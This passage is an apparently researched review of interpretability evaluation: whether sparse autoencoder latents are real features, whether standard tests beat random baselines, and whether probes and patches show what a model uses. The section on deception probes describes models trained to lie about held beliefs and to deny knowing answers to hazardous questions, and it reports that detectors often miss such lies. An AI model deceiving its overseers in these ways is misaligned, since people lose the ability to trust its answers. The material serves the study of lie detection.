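A third theorem covers hierarchies, and concludes that a large enough dictionary will have latents for both general and specific features. This seems to contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain nested latents. The difference is that Dorrell's objective penalises total activity, whereas Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents and allow enough of them for both levels. Even so, the directions are not unique. In the earlier example of "short", where s is the direction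 for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word itself,

s + t = (1 + λ)s + (t − λs)

for any λ of zero or more. Every choice of λ uses two latents, so the data determine when each latent is active but not the exact direction of the specific one.

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was usually zero and never above 15%.

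They also found that general features could disappear and return as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of the examples starting with "ab". The figure was 24% with 2,048 latents and 95% with 131,072. The dip went away when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active latents as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit probably caused it.

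These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only split features into smaller pieces. But they do not show that the embedding models use the recurring directions, and nobody has yet run the same tests on a language model's residual stream.

### Realism, pragmatism and levels of description

Realists hold that a model has definite features and that better tools will converge on them. The latents that recur across seeds and sizes support this view. A falling percentage of shared latents doesn't refute it, because the number of shared latents can still grow. For example, 42% of 33,000 latents is about 14,000, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, though these figures come from different models.

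A realist can attribute the remaining disagreement to short training, the wrong sparsity, or rare features that each run captures only in part. A realist also doesn't have to believe that every feature is a single direction. If the circle that represents the weekdays counts as one feature, two dictionaries that divide it differently may still be describing the same feature.

If those explanations are right, large dictionaries with enough training and suitable sparsity should agree with each other much more than the ones Paulo and Belrose studied. This agreement still wouldn't prove that the shared latents are correct, since every run might absorb "starts with S" into "short" in the same way.

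Pragmatists, including Paulo and Belrose, judge a decomposition by its usefulness. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. When they used single latents to classify text, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

Pragmatism is compatible with any amount of disagreement between dictionaries, but it does not explain why so many latents reappeared in nearly all of the 96 GPT-2 runs. Some uses of a dictionary also depend on facts about the model. An incomplete dictionary may be good enough for finding examples of a concept, but concluding that a model does not represent something requires a complete list.

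A third view is that several levels of description can all be accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this view in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if it allows the data to be described more briefly than by listing every element, even if the description contains some errors. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. An observer can predict the grid cell by cell, or treat a certain group of five cells as a "glider" that moves diagonally. Describing the grid in terms of gliders is much quicker and no less true.

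This view fits the results on dictionary size. A small dictionary's latent for punctuation and a large dictionary's latent for commas can both describe something real about the model, at different levels of detail. The view fits the seed results less easily, because two dictionaries of the same size don't obviously differ in level of detail. But Dennett also allowed that two people might see different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no fact about which was right. The unstable latents in GPT-2 could be such a case if different axes describe their shared subspace equally well.

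The evidence so far seems to favour realism about the common features that keep recurring, and Dennett's view about how finely to divide them. Some dictionaries are still better than others, because a latent labelled "starts with S" that does not activate on "short" is misleading at any level of detail.

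## Can the usual tests tell a real feature from an artefact?

Latents that reappear in every training run can still be wrong, because every run has the same bias. Researchers therefore also test dictionaries, usually by reconstruction, automated labelling, sparse probing, causal editing and steering. A high score on one of these tests is evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features only if a dictionary that hadn't found them would score lower.

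### What an artefact needs in order to pass

To reconstruct activations well, a dictionary only needs directions that add up to the right total. The merged latent for "short" did this perfectly.

Automated labelling scores measure how well a language model can use a latent's description to guess which new passages activate it. Often half of the passages activate the latent and the rest are random text, which makes the task fairly easy. An artefact can therefore score well if it is active on some recognisable kind of text, and even random directions can meet that condition. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people sets of sentences that scored highest along various directions in the language model BERT. The readers found a common pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly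 chosen sentences.

In sparse probing, researchers choose a concept, such as a person's profession, and pick the latent whose activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They then measure how well that latent classifies new texts. When there are many latents to choose from, an artefact can pass this test by luck. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction for a given concept. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09.

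RAVEL is a common benchmark for causal editing. Researchers take the model's activation for "Paris", replace some of its latents with their values for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The score averages success at changing one attribute and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that changes either nothing or everything should therefore score about 0.5. Artefacts can score higher only if some set of latents together contains the country and little else, but no single latent has to mean anything.

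Steering tests a latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, or by suppressing the latent, and checking whether the change in output fits the latent's label. An artefact can pass this test if it points partly along a direction that affects the output. For example, if a latent's direction is 0.6f + 0.8r, where f is a real feature's direction and r is an irrelevant direction at right angles to it, moving the activation 10 units along the latent moves it 6 units along f.

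Labelling and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Adding a latent's direction tests the decoder, so a latent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In Bal's (2026) experiment on artificial data, a well-trained dictionary had latents that pointed almost exactly along 22 known features, but two of those latents stayed inactive whenever their feature was present.

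### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To remove everything the models had learned, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations and labelled 100 latents from each.

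In the largest model, the labelling scores for random and trained weights overlapped. The trained weights had a clearer advantage in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that labelling scores distinguished trained from random weights in a one-layer model.

The scores did fall almost to chance in one control, in which Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. Labelling can therefore detect that the input has no structure, even when it fails to detect that a model has learned nothing.

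A likely reason is that text already has the kind of structure an SAE is trained to find. Any particular word is rare, and even a random network usually turns it into a recognisable pattern of activity. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve this sparse structure or add to it. Their toy examples show that both are possible, but don't establish which one explains the result.

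Most latents from the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. The labels for the random models may well have been accurate, since "active on the word 'watermelon'" can correctly describe a latent in an untrained network. But such a label doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

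### Known features in artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover features that the researchers had built into artificial activations. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

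When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

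They argue that real activations should be harder still, because real features are correlated. In one respect, though, the artificial data is unusually hard. A sum of 20 random features, each of strength 1, has a length of about √20, so its projection on an unrelated direction is typically

√20 ÷ √100 = 0.45

An active feature has an average projection of 1. If the projections are normally distributed, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will exceed 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features out of 73,728, gives only about 5 such features. The 7 to 9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much SAEs recover from real models. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss over nine-tenths of the features.

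### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, which come with no list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns:

- **Frozen decoder:** The latents keep their random starting directions, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
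- **Frozen encoder:** Each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training can adjust only its threshold and its decoder direction.

If the tests measured whether a dictionary had found the model's features, these SAEs should have done much worse. In the paper's headline comparison, they scored 0.87 on labelling against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Here are more detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

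| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline figures use the best baseline for each test. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline did about as well as the trained SAE on every test.

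The frozen-decoder SAE's probing score is also less surprising than it looks, because single-latent probing depends on when latents are active, which this SAE's encoder had learned normally. Causal editing depends on the decoder's directions, and on that test the SAE scored 0.55, not much better than an edit that does nothing. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the SAE's latents scored above 0.7 on labelling.

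The soft-frozen decoder's result is the hardest to dismiss, but this decoder is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have practically no chance of matching a given feature closely. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a real feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Partly learned directions therefore seem to be enough for this test.

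The usefulness of the causal editing test also depends on the layer. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which is so close to 0.5 that the test is of little use for judging any dictionary there.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgement of SAEs themselves, and that seems right. The baselines show that each score can be high even when an important part of the dictionary is random or nearly random, but they don't show that training achieves nothing.

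Some of the tests are also too noisy to detect small differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the standard tests five times on one fixed SAE from the same layer of Gemma. Two single-latent probing scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, reduced this threshold to 0.004.

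Chanin then checked the tests on artificial data containing 16,384 known features. Sparse probing tended to rank better dictionaries higher, but its scores clustered near the maximum. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although the average cosine between an SAE's latents and the matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test, spurious correlation removal, measures how much a biased classifier improves when researchers remove the latents linked to a misleading cue. A dictionary of true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin could not check labelling or RAVEL this way, because the artificial features have no meaning to put into words and there is no language model to edit.

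### Tests that separate trained dictionaries from random ones

Transformers trained on board games are real trained models, and researchers know which properties to look for in them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The chess model was never shown a board, but 99.8% of its predicted moves were legal, and researchers could recover the board position from its activations with linear probes.

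For each of the 768 combinations of piece and square, such as a white knight on f3, the researchers found the latent that detected it best. The average F1 score was 0.48 for the best dictionaries, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights. They also reconstructed whole boards using only latents that had been at least 95% precise in other games. These reconstructions scored 0.85 for the trained transformer and 0.01 for the random one.

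The gap is probably so large because a random network can pass along a move it has received but has not been trained to work out where the pieces now stand. Surface clues can still inflate the scores. At layer 1 of the trained model, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares.

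Linear probes scored 0.98 on both tests, so even the best dictionaries missed information that the model had. Heap and colleagues also caution that chess is very different from language, where a rare word often corresponds to a meaningful concept. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda designed a test for ordinary language. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Makelov and colleagues changed a few latents to imitate a prompt with, say, a different name, then compared the result with what happened when they pasted in the whole activation from that other prompt.

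The limit on the number of latents matters because enough random directions can add up to almost any change. Under this limit, an SAE whose decoder was frozen at its random initial values did markedly worse than trained SAEs. The trained SAEs still did worse than dictionaries the researchers built from the known names and their order.

Random dictionaries can also do worse than SAEs on more practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random encoder of the same width and sparsity. On three biomedical matching tasks, the SAE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.10 to 0.13 higher. This score is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The difference is good evidence that the SAE had learned something useful, but it does not show that individual latents correspond to features of the model.

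### Checking latents one at a time

A dictionary can beat a random one on average and still contain many bad latents. Someone who searches thousands of latents for a link to sentiment, for example, will find some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but the procedure creates them without using the sentiment labels.

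A classifier then receives both the latents and their knockoffs. For each latent j, let W_j be the size of the classifier's weight on the latent minus the size of its weight on the knockoff. If the latent has nothing to add about sentiment, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The negative values therefore show how many positive ones to expect by luck:

estimated share of false discoveries = (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of latents with W ≥ t)

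Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences, and chose the lowest threshold t that kept the estimate at or below 10%. The procedure selected 129 latents, which means at most 11 had scores of −t or lower.

The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but a latent's activity is never negative and is often exactly zero, so the true error rate could differ from 10%. The conclusion that the other 75% of latents are mostly noise also does not follow, because a good latent for French text should fail a test about sentiment. And a latent for the word "terrible" in a random network could pass, because the test concerns what a latent reveals about the text, not how the model uses the latent.

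Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for a different fault, a latent's failure to activate on passages that fit its label. Labelling tests seldom include such passages because they mostly compare passages that activate the latent with random ones. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of those that also activated the latent. They call this fraction the latent's sensitivity.

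The test covered 1,347 latents with labelling scores of at least 0.9, from a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million latents. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The failures were not simply due to bad imitations. In a blinded comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% of those that did activate it.

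Absorption would cause failures like this, and average sensitivity did fall as dictionaries grew. Alternatively, some latents may track a distinction that people don't notice. Either way, the label would be a poor guide to when the latent is active. But high sensitivity doesn't show that the model uses a latent, since even in a random network, a latent for a single word could be perfectly sensitive.

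### Steering as evidence

Interventions come closer to showing that the model uses a feature. Shi and colleagues review an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. When the researchers added a harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. An arbitrary direction seems unlikely to have this effect, although the experiment did not measure side effects on other behaviour.

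A latent's label is often a poor guide to its effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents in an Anthropic model that were active on a question about the colour of grass and appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect on the answer. The second latent's connections to later latents suggested that it was about numerical colour codes, so Goel and colleagues asked the model about the code for green. Suppressing the second latent then changed the answer to the code for blue.

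The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, where a score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first and guessing would give about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the passages that most strongly activated each latent. Adding the later latents that each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words that each one promotes improved it further to 0.355. The sample is small and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but in these cases Claude did barely better than guessing when it had only the usual evidence for a label.

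This may help explain why SAEs have done badly in some steering comparisons. In a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), SAE latents scored 0.165 out of 2. A direction computed from the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and prompting the model scored 0.894. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used labelled data to choose the latents, steering improved considerably, though prompting was still better. A low score can therefore mean that researchers picked the wrong latent from a dictionary that contained a useful one.

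A successful intervention also doesn't show that the dictionary has divided the model correctly. For example, ablating the absorbed latent for "short" had a large effect. Another problem is that large interventions can push activations outside their normal range. In image generators, Cassano and colleagues (2026) found that erasing a concept this way left visible flaws in 43 to 61% of the images, compared with 1 to 2% normally.

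### How much weight to give each test

Reconstruction and labelling scores should count for very little in deciding whether a latent is a feature of the model. Reconstruction scores are still useful for measuring how much a dictionary leaves out, and labelling scores for checking whether a description fits the text. Single-latent probing is only slightly better evidence. Knockoffs are best used to rule out chance correlations, and sensitivity tests to catch misleading labels.

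The tests using chess boards and limited edits in GPT-2 deserve much more weight, because random versions of the model or dictionary clearly fail them. But both need a task where researchers already know what to look for. For an unfamiliar latent in a large model, a reasonable substitute is to predict which prompts it will affect and how, then intervene on it and compare the results with those for similar-looking latents and random directions of the same size. The prediction about colour codes was a small example, although Goel and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions.

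## Do probes find what the model uses or only what can be read from it?

Researchers label a dictionary's latents after training, but they choose a probe's property beforehand. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property is present. If x is (3, 4), w is (1, −0.5) and b is 0, the score is 1 and the estimated probability is 73%.

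Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the examples the researcher labelled "yes" and low for the rest. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the "yes" examples minus that of the "no" examples. Either way, the labels determine in advance what the probe can find. A probe trained on statements labelled true and false gives every activation a truth score, even if the model represents only which statements people often make. It is called a truth score because of the labels, but training only fits w to separate the two groups.

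### High accuracy on an untrained network

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly from the first layer and 96.6% from the second. When they replaced those layers with an untrained network, a linear probe still labeled 96.3% correctly.

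The likely reason is that most words have one usual part of speech. An untrained network passes on enough information to identify each word, so the probe learns which part of speech goes with it even though the network has learned no grammar.

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

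selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the first layer of ELMo, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a gap (or "selectivity") of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task, and it could memorise most of the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

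A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 20.6. This suggests that it relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Its own probe scored 74.48% on such a task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Since the activations do contain the word's identity, a control score partly measures how easily a probe can read it. Selectivity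 is therefore more useful for comparing probes than as an absolute measure.

It also helps to design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

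### How a probe learns the wrong property

Even when the model represents the labeled property, a probe may find something that merely accompanies it. Suppose that every true statement in a training set is affirmative and every false one contains "not", and that the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the second is 3 for statements with "not" and 0 for the others. The true statements are then at (1, 0) and the false ones at (0, 3).

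Subtracting the averages gives w = (1, −3). True statements in the training data score 1 and false ones −9, so a threshold of −4 separates them perfectly. A true statement that contains "not", such as "Paris is not in Italy", has activation (1, 3) and scores −8, so the probe classifies it as false. A false statement without "not" has activation (0, 0) and scores 0, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe is wrong on every example where the training pattern reverses, although the first coordinate would have given the right answer each time.

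*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier probes for truth or deception that had instead picked up negation, the probability of the text, its style, or scenarios that merely involved deception.

### Looking for truth without labels

Labels cause a further problem when the aim is to find out what a model knows, because people can label only what they know themselves. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without telling it which answers are true. The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives these texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its loss is

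(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to each. Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number of letters in the question is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute the property or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

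Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Without the added words, CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data recovered the sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two standard methods instead mostly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes.

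A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another test used a prompt in which Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's answers for companies and correct answers for everything else. The two standard methods mostly kept giving correct answers.

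Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever property is most prominent in the activations. They expect more sophisticated versions to have similar trouble, because a good language model needs to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They also admit that the probe for Alice's explicit opinion may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent an opinion.

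In all of these experiments, an ordinary probe trained with correct labels worked well. The information was therefore available, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Labels for lies are uncertain because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found limited evidence that most of the models earlier researchers had trained to lie held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models. Each had a belief or habit that it mentioned in its written reasoning but denied in its answers. One assumed that the user was female and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

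They compared these models with models that were simply told to lie. One detector, the Apollo probe, is trained on true and false facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

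| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless. Part of the failure therefore lies in the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The original work on the probe had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. That figure also depended on the threshold, and it fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set it.

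The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed the model to lie about gender instead of training it to, the Apollo probe still scored near chance, so it probably doesn't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie had weakened that probe. On the models trained to lie, a language model that read their written reasoning scored 0.82, better than either probe, but the researchers had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed what the model believed.

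Al Zami and colleagues examined what such detectors respond to, using a set of lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using the activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

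To remove the influence of wording, researchers selected 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested directions built from activations recorded while the model played deceptive and honest characters. At Llama's middle layer, none of these directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions could.

They had more success with a direction based on knowledge. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denial after each, so the denial was a lie only when the model could answer. The difference between the average activations for the two sets separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. This direction may also track something that merely correlates with knowledge, since a text classifier could tell the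 two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

### When an intervention finds a route the model does not use

None of these tests shows whether later layers use what the probe reads, so researchers also patch activations along the probe's direction. For a direction v of length one, they replace the activation x with

x + (v·x′ − v·x) v

where x′ is the activation from another input. Only the part of x that lies along v changes. If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents the property along v and uses it.

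Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number n through three hidden units:

h₁ = n, h₂ = 0, h₃ = n

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = n

Only h₃ affects the output. The first unit contains the number but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

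We can now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. They differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1. The patch changes the output because it adds part of the difference in the disconnected unit, h₁, to the dormant unit, h₂, which affects the output.

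A probe's direction could easily mix a part that later layers can read with a part they can't, because training rewards the probe for separating the examples, and either part can help it do that. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect what the layer writes.

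Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, again using the sentence in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier work had found that one of the middle MLP layers contributed little to this task. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in that layer that seemed to represent the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they took out the disconnected part. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation slightly increased the preference, which would be strange if the layer normally carried this information. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

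The same search found a direction in the residual stream that passed these checks. Patching it removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, so the model now tended to favour the wrong one. Patching only the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can read removed 127.5%.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, object to calling this an illusion. They argue, among other things, that the check for a disconnected part also rejects h₃, the unit the model actually uses. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on it. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

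This depends on using the shortened vector. If the vector is scaled back to length one, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects it. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The example illustrates the mechanism well but is too small for this check to tell the two directions apart.

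Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the units in this network depend on the choice of coordinates. After a suitable rotation, the misleading direction takes the place of h₃. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components, which they consider a less natural way to describe the model.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is weak. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentage of preference removed can be misleading, because a model whose confidence in the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half of its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so removing half of the preference through one of them is a lot. In another experiment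 on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues rightly say that such a direction may not generalise.

Wu and colleagues got similar measurements when they repeated the search on GPT-2. Patching the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, while patching the MLP layer changed 4%. The dispute is mainly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues see a direction that works through a dormant route as a discovery about the network's structure. That is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. The objection still holds for what it normally does, because a successful patch shows that a direction can control the output but not that the model ordinarily uses it to do so.

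### What further evidence each claim needs

A good score on new examples shows that this kind of probe can read the labelled property from the activations, at least for data like its training data. Stronger claims, such as that the model uses the property, need further tests.

| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model's training made the property readable | Run the same probe on an untrained network, and add a control task |
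| The probe responds to the property and not to a correlate | Use examples where the suspected correlate is constant or reversed |
| The probe can detect new kinds of case | Test it on such cases with verified labels, at a threshold chosen beforehand |
| The model uses the property | Patch the direction in the residual stream on new examples, and compare the effect with random directions and with patching the whole activation |
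| The model uses it in the way an explanation describes | Identify which components write and read the direction, then predict the effect of changing them |

The residual stream is a better place to patch than an MLP layer because everything the model has computed so far at that token passes through it. A patch there is less likely to work by activating a route the model doesn't normally use, though one successful patch isn't enough to rule this out.

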